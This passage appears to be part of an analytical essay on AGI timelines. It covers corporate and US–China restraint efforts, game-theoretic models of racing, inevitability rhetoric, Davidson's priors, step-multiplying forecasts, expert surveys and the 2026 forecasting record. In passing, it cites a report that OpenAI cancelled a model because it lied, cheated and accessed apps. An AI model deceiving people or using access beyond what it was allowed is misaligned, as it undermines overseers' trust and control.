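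Lasting prevention would need China's agreement. In September the United States and China arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomed. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports on a second meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control". A hotline can keep an accident from turning into a conflict, and requiring human control restricts what kind of AI people build, but neither limits how capable AI may become. Small agreements sometimes lead to larger ones, though. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, but nine years would be a long time in AI development.

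In *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". A developer could stay within that limit and still build a system that matches people at most cognitive work. The proposal concerns what happens after AGI, so it does little to make AGI less likely.

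### Pressure to continue

Anthropic's record shows how weak a promise of restraint can be when only one company makes it. Frontier Voices' *Competition* recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. Amodei writes that Anthropic would still stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. But outsiders cannot easily check what a company believes, and if one company did stop, the others could continue. Even if Anthropic had kept the pledge forever, it would probably only have delayed AGI.

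Companies that try to slow down together risk antitrust lawsuits. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed not to compete when they publicly supported slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

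The lawsuit makes even a modest private agreement between the companies riskier, so delaying AGI becomes harder to arrange, but it is not evidence that they made a secret agreement. It is less of an obstacle to preventing AGI, because only governments could enforce a lasting ban, and companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another.

Investors have kept funding faster development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators but leaves the companies to police themselves. The same day, OpenAI presented a range of more independent AI products and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing described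 a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with two more GPT-6 models the week before.

Investment on this scale also gives many people a reason to want development to continue. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a government that halted development would make millions of savers poorer. But this investment is weak evidence that the effort will last for decades, because nearly every developer would lose funding at once if investors lost confidence. Research would probably continue on a smaller scale, as work on neural networks did when funding collapsed in earlier decades, so a crash would be another cause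 of delay. None of the events of 2026 is good evidence that anyone can hold the hazard rate at zero.

### How a belief can help make itself true

Many people who expect others to build AGI conclude that they might as well build it themselves. A game with two developers shows when this reasoning makes sense. Each developer chooses to build AGI or refrain, without knowing what the other will do. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one developer's payoffs.

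| | The rival refrains | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both refrain. But a developer that refrains while its rival builds gets nothing, so the best choice depends on p, the chance that the rival builds:

Average payoff from refraining = 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p

Average payoff from building = 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

Refraining is better when 4 − 4p is greater than 3 − p, which means when p, the chance that the other developer will build, is below one third. Suppose each developer thinks this chance is 20%. Refraining is then worth 3.2 and building 2.8, so both refrain. If each thinks the chance is 50%, refraining is worth 2 and building 2.5, so both build and end up with 2 each. The technology and the developers' wishes are the same in both cases. In the second case both developers will feel that they were right, although they could have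 had 4 each if they had trusted each other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

The result changes if a developer that builds alone gets 5 instead of 3. The average payoff from building is 5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p, which is greater than 4 − 4p for every value of p. A developer should therefore build even if it is sure its rival will refrain. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building but both would prefer that neither did. Here a belief in inevitability does no harm, because the developers would build anyway.

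The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, developers only need good reason to trust each other, which inspections or a public promise might provide. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. If a government fined every builder 1.5 units, building alone would yield 3.5 and building together 0.5. Refraining would then be the better choice if the rival was less than 50% likely to build. A fine of more than 2 would make refraining better whatever the rival did.

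It is harder for a company to trust its rivals to refrain from building AGI when there are more of them. Suppose a company has five rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of building, and it gets nothing if it refrains while any of them builds. The chance that at least one builds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This is above the threshold of one third, so the company should build even in the stag hunt, although it would refrain if it faced only one of these rivals.

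Real developers also make the choice repeatedly, which can help them cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that breaks an agreement gains 1 in that round, getting 5 instead of 4, but loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by always building. The company therefore does better by keeping the agreement if the chance of another round is always above one third. But if a developer expected one secret push to produce AGI and put it permanently ahead, it would expect no later round in which its rival could punish it.

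Believing that AGI is inevitable can raise the third factor through such games, and may make AGI arrive earlier by attracting money and talented people, but it cannot make AGI findable.

### Which game developers think they are playing

Axios calls the AI companies' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI may be safer if everyone slows down but any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well, since refraining alone has a payoff of 0 in both games. If a company were sure that everyone else would hold back, it would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement also leaves open which game the companies are in, because its signatories describe pressure on each company and country that players would feel in both games.

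Some remarks suggest a stag hunt. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until companies share safety standards. Voluntary slowdowns could spread in a stag hunt, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma each company would be tempted to keep going while the others slowed down. Amodei's first step also fits the stag hunt, because outside evaluators would give rivals a reason to believe that Anthropic is keeping its word.

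Amodei also thinks a responsible company can change its competitors' incentives. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them to join, and he reports that other companies then become much more interested in those practices. This may work for practices that are easy to adopt or popular with staff. Giving up a lead in the race for AGI is a much bigger sacrifice, and Anthropic's own change of policy in February suggests that such pressure has limits.

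OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* allows for both games. It calls for collective action among companies, together with government measures that "shift incentives", which changes the payoffs, and make it easier to monitor developers, which builds trust.

The sources mostly assume that countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei cites the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first as a reason not to stop, which implies that he expects them to continue if democracies stop. He may be right, but Chinese officials could reason the same way about the United States. Each side's expectation that the other will continue would then help cause the other to continue. The talks between the two governments are too recent, and their results too vague, to show whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

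Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous AGI would be. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared a coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Someone who believes that would not give building alone a payoff of 5, or even 3, because the builder would suffer from the disaster too. Someone who expects AGI to be safe and hugely profitable might prefer to build regardless of what others do, and might not accept that mutual restraint is better than mutual building. The founders of Mechanize, who want to hasten automation, appear to hold this view. Evidence about the danger can therefore change whether people keep trying to build AGI without changing how difficult it is to build.

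### Inevitability as rhetoric

Some scholars study how people use claims of inevitability to gain authority. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording supports the position of the person or institution behind it. He chose essays of the same type by the heads of competing companies to separate what the companies share from what is personal.

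Barkett finds that the two essays share four features. Each writer distances himself from hype or acknowledges complexity, then makes sweeping predictions. Each presents AGI as the next stage of human progress. Each mentions risks without changing his optimistic conclusion. Each describes a future that seems to need companies like his, but hardly mentions that they are businesses. Barkett thinks a leading AI company's position pushes its head towards this kind of essay, and he does not accuse either writer of bad faith.

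The evidence that both essays treat AGI as inevitable is uneven. Altman writes of a path to the "Intelligence Age", and Barkett argues that a path implies a destination that exists before anyone decides to walk there. But Altman also writes that "human will" helps pave the path, which leaves room for people to choose otherwise. Amodei comes closest to claiming inevitability in a passage about humanity's movement towards democracy and the rule of law, and even there he hedges with "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

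The comparison also has no control group. Two executives might write similar essays because of their position, or because they know the same research and honestly draw the same conclusion from it. Comparing their essays with those of university researchers who expect AGI but don't run a company could help tell these explanations apart. Barkett says he studies how the essays work, not whether they persuade anyone, so his analysis can't show that talk of inevitability has made AGI more likely. But he draws on earlier research into technological expectations, which describes how a promise can attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that help people fulfil it.

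James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital culture, makes a more political argument in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. He argues that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and leave its future to a small group of technologists. He also thinks that attention to a hypothetical superintelligence distracts people from harm that AI systems already do. The public debate of 2026 only partly supports his argument. Legislators proposed a ban and thousands of people argued about a slowdown, many of them because they took the arrival of superintelligence seriously, so predicting superintelligence can also alarm people into resisting it.

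Commercial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. A vaccine maker profits when people believe its vaccine works, and the vaccine may work very well. Investors are more likely to fund a company if they think AGI is coming, so the company's word is weak evidence, but test results and mathematical proofs are no weaker because a company benefits from them. Arguments for restraint can serve a company's interests just as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown might protect Anthropic's lead. Karpf concludes that Amodei should not decide the pace, but Amodei could still be right that somebody should slow it.

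Sarma and colleagues warn that AGI forecasts shape what they predict, and this applies even when the forecaster has nothing to sell. A government that expects AGI soon might fund a national project or negotiate a treaty, so the same forecast could bring AGI closer or push it back. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that depend on stated choices, because an official who is told only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any action would change that chance. For AGI, a forecaster could give one probability assuming the United States and China limit their largest training runs, and another assuming they do not.

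## Forecasts that turn possibility into dated probabilities

Someone can believe that AGI is possible and that work on it will continue without knowing whether the chance of AGI by 2040 is closer to 5% or 50%. Forecasters estimate that chance by extrapolating from the length of the search so far, multiplying the probabilities of the remaining steps, counting alternative routes, or asking people who follow the field. Each method assumes values for some factors in the product, and these assumptions are easy to miss.

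### Learning from years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Since then this person has learned only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person could reasonably have given, at the end of 2020, to AGI being built by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost.

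He starts from a rule the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the chance is the same every day but unknown, and that at first every value is equally likely. For AGI, the same assumptions give a 1/(n + 2) chance of success in the next year after n years of failure. After 64 years that is 1 in 66, and the chance of success within the next 16 years is about 20%.

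This is far too optimistic. The same rule implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure rises to 99% if we count in months instead of years, although nothing about AI has changed.

Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible chance of success in the first year, f. With his preferred setting for how much each failure counts, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/f + n), so the chance of failure is (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n). When we multiply these chances of failure for m years in a row, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Subtracting the result from 1 gives

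P(AGI within the next m years) = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

With f = 1/300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or about 4%. Other values of f give very different answers.

| First-year chance, f | Time needed for even odds, counted from 1956 | Chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1 year | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 9% |
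| 1/300 | 299 years | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 years | 0.5% |

Davidson favours values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and thinks it would be hard to justify anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50. Across that wider range the answer varies more than twentyfold, so it depends almost entirely on a number that the formula cannot supply. He estimates that number from reference classes, one of which consists of 11 ambitious scientific and technological goals that took a median of 75 years to achieve. Assuming even odds of success within 75 years would give about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, but the list leaves out goals that nobody achieved. Davidson calls all his arguments from reference classes fairly weak.

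The decades of failure matter less than people tend to think. If f is 1/300, 64 failures lower the next year's chance only to 1/364. Someone who gives a much smaller chance of AGI by 2036 must therefore have expected AGI to take many centuries from the start.

The formula also makes eventual success certain, because its hazard rate (1 in 300, then 1 in 301 and so on) falls so slowly. Using the formula alone therefore means setting both findability and continued effort to 1. Davidson partly corrects for this by starting with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. With f at 1/300, the years of failure raise that to about 12%, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 only slightly, from 4.2% to 3.7%, but limits the chance that it ever arrives to 88%.

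Davidson also counts attempts by researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years. Both have grown quickly, so a decade contains many more attempts, and his central estimate rises from 4% to 8% when he counts working years and to 15% when he counts computing power. His overall estimate, which combines these methods, is about 8% by 2036, though he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

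A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at building AGI would be. The middle column of the table partly addresses this objection, since people can have a rough view of how long an ambitious project should take without imagining separate attempts. A more serious limitation is that Davidson's isolated person knows nothing about what AI systems can do. In 2021 this probably made short-term estimates too high, as Davidson says, because AI was then far from general, but by late 2026 it probably makes them too low. He meant his 8% as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, so quoting it as a current forecast is a mistake.

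### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster who wants to use details about the technology can list the events that must happen and multiply their probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), written for a forecasting contest about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical work, at human cost or less. They estimated ten probabilities, each assuming that the earlier events happen.

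| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running a system costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail the effort | 70% |
| Caution or delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% |
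| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The first five conditions alone reduce the chance to about 1.1%, so most of the pessimism is about technology and cost rather than disasters. The low estimate also depends on the high standard the contest set. Without the conditions on robots, running costs and the mass production of chips, the remaining seven give about 9%, which is closer to the chance of a system that matches people at cognitive work but may be too expensive to use widely.

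The result is also very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Halving each of the ten chances of failure, so that a 60% chance of success becomes 80% and a 90% chance becomes 95%, raises the product from 0.4% to 12%. Few people could confidently say which set of numbers is better.

Critics call this kind of estimate a case of the multiple-stage fallacy, named by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50% each, his chance of surviving all six was about 2%, and he won the nomination the next year. One such result is weak evidence against the method, but the method can still produce estimates that are too low. Even people who remember that each chance is conditional on the earlier stages may hesitate to call any stage nearly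 certain, or overlook ways around one.

A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the online summary of the paper, suspected a different error, that the forecast counted the same obstacle twice. The 60% chance given for algorithms seemed to the commenter to cover everything that could keep AGI from being feasible, yet later steps lowered the chance again in case the algorithms were too slow or expensive.

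Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did try to make each probability conditional on the earlier ones. They gave cheap chips a higher probability, and raised the risks of war and regulation, because they assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. They also pointed out that an AGI cannot help build the chips and power stations needed to train it, and that only its less capable predecessors can. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that success in one step makes all the others easy. But those predecessors can help a great deal, and by 2026 they had already attracted enormous investment in chips and data centres.

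Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that the final figure is much lower than their intuition. The calculation may correct their intuition, but because it depends on ten uncertain inputs, the gap may also mean that some of those inputs are wrong.

### Adding the routes

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues in the opposite direction. He describes several paths to intelligence beyond the human level, including AI, brain emulation and biological enhancement, and says that having many paths should make us more confident of getting there, because if one is blocked, another may still be open. Biologically enhanced people would not be AGI, but developers could also try to build AGI in several ways, such as enlarging today's language models, training systems mainly by practice on checkable tasks, inventing a new kind of network, or copying a brain.

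Suppose each of the four routes has a 30% chance of succeeding by some date. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. But a single obstacle, such as a lasting worldwide ban or a shortage of computing power, could block all of them. The table shows how the chance of at least one success changes when each route's chance stays at 30% but more of the risk comes from a shared obstacle.

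| Chance of an obstacle that blocks every route | Chance for each route without it | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 76% |
| 25% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 60% | 49% |
| 70% | 100% | 30% |

In the last row, three of the four routes add nothing. And if there is a 50% chance that a shared obstacle blocks every route, even a thousand routes cannot raise the total probability above 50%.

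Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest when the routes would fail for different reasons. The first three routes probably have a lot in common, since they use the same chips, compete for the same investors and rely on machine learning. If AGI requires a philosophical idea that we don't yet have, as Deutsch argues, the lack of it might block all three but not brain emulation. Brain emulation therefore adds more to the total probability than another variety of neural network would, at least in forecasts that look far enough ahead.

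A forecaster who treats connected events as independent will be too pessimistic when multiplying the steps in a route and too optimistic when combining several routes. For example, two steps with a 50% chance each have a 25% chance of both succeeding if they are independent, but a 50% chance if they always succeed or fail together. The sensible approach is to list a few routes, break each into steps, and explicitly allow for whatever they share.

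### What surveys ask

Surveys leave all these calculations to the respondents. Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and answers common criticisms of them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey appeared in a journal only in October 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers answered it before most of the AI progress that forecasters discuss today.

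The survey's median dates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The first is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second is when machines can do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text, attribute the later date to the time needed for economic deployment. But the survey told people to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions. More likely, the date was later because people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about a real job may bring to mind difficulties that the words "every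 task" do not.

Both dates had also moved earlier since the 2022 survey, from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations. Questions that ask for the chance by a given year have produced later dates than questions that ask for the year when the chance reaches 50%. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such changes in wording at 10 to 15 years.

Analysts then have to turn the answers into one forecast. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each researcher's pairs and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 90%, 30% and 10%. The mean is 43% and the median is 30%, and neither is clearly the right summary of the group's views.

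### The panels of 2026

The largest recent panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting political and economic events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's April and May 2026 survey, which asked about AGI directly. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of their labour.

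The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives before then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

A headline that says "experts expect AGI by 2050" would drop the condition. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional probability passes 50% only around 2057. The calculation is rough because the median answers to different questions may come from different people, but it shows that a conditional date can make AGI look several years closer than the panel thinks.

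The panelists predicted whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than whether it would exist. This avoids the need for a referee but requires them to forecast other people's opinions. An earlier LEAP question caused confusion for a related reason. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics objected to a result that seemed to give a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would say that events most resembled the rapid scenario. If everyone were sure that exactly 23% would say so, the chance of a majority saying so would be zero. The institute corrected the wording.

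Medians also hide much disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the panel's first surveys, finds that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the rest from each person's own uncertainty. A median of 2050 therefore does not mean that most experts think 2050 is about right.

### The record so far

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, so the best available test is how accurate people were on questions that now have answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, examined 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that events those leaders predicted would happen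 in six months usually took 6 to 18 months.

The misses include an old survey result and a recent panel's forecasts. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are tests of difficult mathematics and programming.

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem (researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Best FrontierMath score (Todd, August 2025) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
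| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score (LEAP experts) | 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the LEAP experts forecast a level of programming performance for 2030 that AI systems reached and passed five years early. The same panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast was not exactly wrong, since the event did happen before 2040, but few people who expected it to happen in 2026 would have given a probability as low as 60%.

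Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before, but not on every measure. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reported that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasters in an earlier contest had underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and some other indicators.

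Other results give less support to the idea that forecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also close on several other tests, though it was about 20 percentage points too low for a set of cybersecurity problems. Forecasters who expected AGI soon did about as well as those who expected it late, so their short-term accuracy gives little reason to trust one group over the other about AGI. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

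People who make bold public predictions often err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five well-known predictions as settled by August. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is small and biased because the five predictions were chosen for their prominence, but Todd's scores also omit most of what people said about AI.

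*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, was also somewhat too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped create the scenario, estimated in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. In October, Todd put overall progress at 70% to 90% of that pace. Actual progress has so far fallen between the typical expert's forecast and the most aggressive forecasts, but closer to the latter than most people expected.

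### Why the 1960s matter

Early AI researchers made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on the foundations of mathematics. Two years later Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

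The recent underestimates still count as evidence despite these failures, because the questions were different. Todd's questions mostly concern test scores, revenue and specific achievements a few years ahead, while Simon and Minsky predicted something close to AGI. Anyone who predicted AGI within twenty years at any time between 1956 and 2006 was wrong, unless AGI is already here. The recent record is therefore good reason to expect faster progress on measured tasks, but it contains no successful forecast of AGI's arrival.

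Simon also extrapolated from successes in logic and games, where a program can easily check its results. Some of the most impressive results of 2026 come from mathematics, which has the same advantage. But unlike Simon, today's forecasters have years of measurements across many kinds of task, on systems that already do paid work. Simon's error alone is therefore not a good reason to dismiss current forecasts.

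### How far to correct a forecast

A simple correction is to assume that forecasters' past errors will continue. The LEAP survey's median date of 2050 was 24 years away. If progress is twice as fast as the experts expected all the way to AGI, the date moves to 2038. If only half of the remaining work goes twice as fast and the rest takes as long as they expected, AGI arrives after 6 + 12 = 18 years, in 2044. The factor of two is only an illustration, but the size of the correction depends on whether the hardest remaining work resembles the work that went faster than forecasters expected.

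Several of the misses also had the same cause, so they count as closer to one surprise than to five or six independent ones. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Several missed when the faster trend continued. Todd had corrected for this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate, so correcting them again would count the same evidence twice.

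The LEAP experts had seen some of this evidence by May 2026, but they answered before the Navier–Stokes proof and GPT-6 Astra. Moving their date several years earlier seems reasonable. Past underestimates of AI progress cannot by themselves justify moving it to 2027, because a date that early also requires evidence about the remaining obstacles.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offered evidence of that kind. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. All the forecasters in Lifland's group then predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Such a system would be so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human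 researchers than do without it. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Only three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's report. A surprise that large should change a forecast, but it also shows that the model was missing something important, and they have not determined what that was.

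They support the new dates with several methods, most of which point to 2027 or the first half of 2028. One extends the recent trend in AI systems' research judgement, another extends the share of Anthropic's research that AI does, and a third runs their older model but keeps only the cases that match METR's estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods rely on METR's report or Anthropic's figures. One mistake in those sources could skew several results, just as one obstacle can block several routes to AGI. The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which sets the factor for continued effort close to 1.

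Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were overreacting to them. METR measured the automation of AI research, but for AI to surpass experts in nearly everything, that research must also solve problems in other areas. Data about other kinds of work may be slow to collect, no matter how many automated researchers a company has. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. If so, AI may be contributing less to its own improvement than Lifland and colleagues think.

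AI systems might eventually make better forecasts about AGI than people do. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but nobody knows how well this skill carries over to less ordinary ones, such as the conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues recommend. Forecasters can practise on hundreds of past elections, but they have no past arrivals of AGI to learn from.

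The dispute between Lifland's group and Tadepalli should be easier to settle than a dispute about 2050. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, the extrapolations that pointed to that year will have failed. If one exists but AI still cannot do most other professional work well into 2028, Tadepalli's doubts about the step from AI research to other work will look much stronger.
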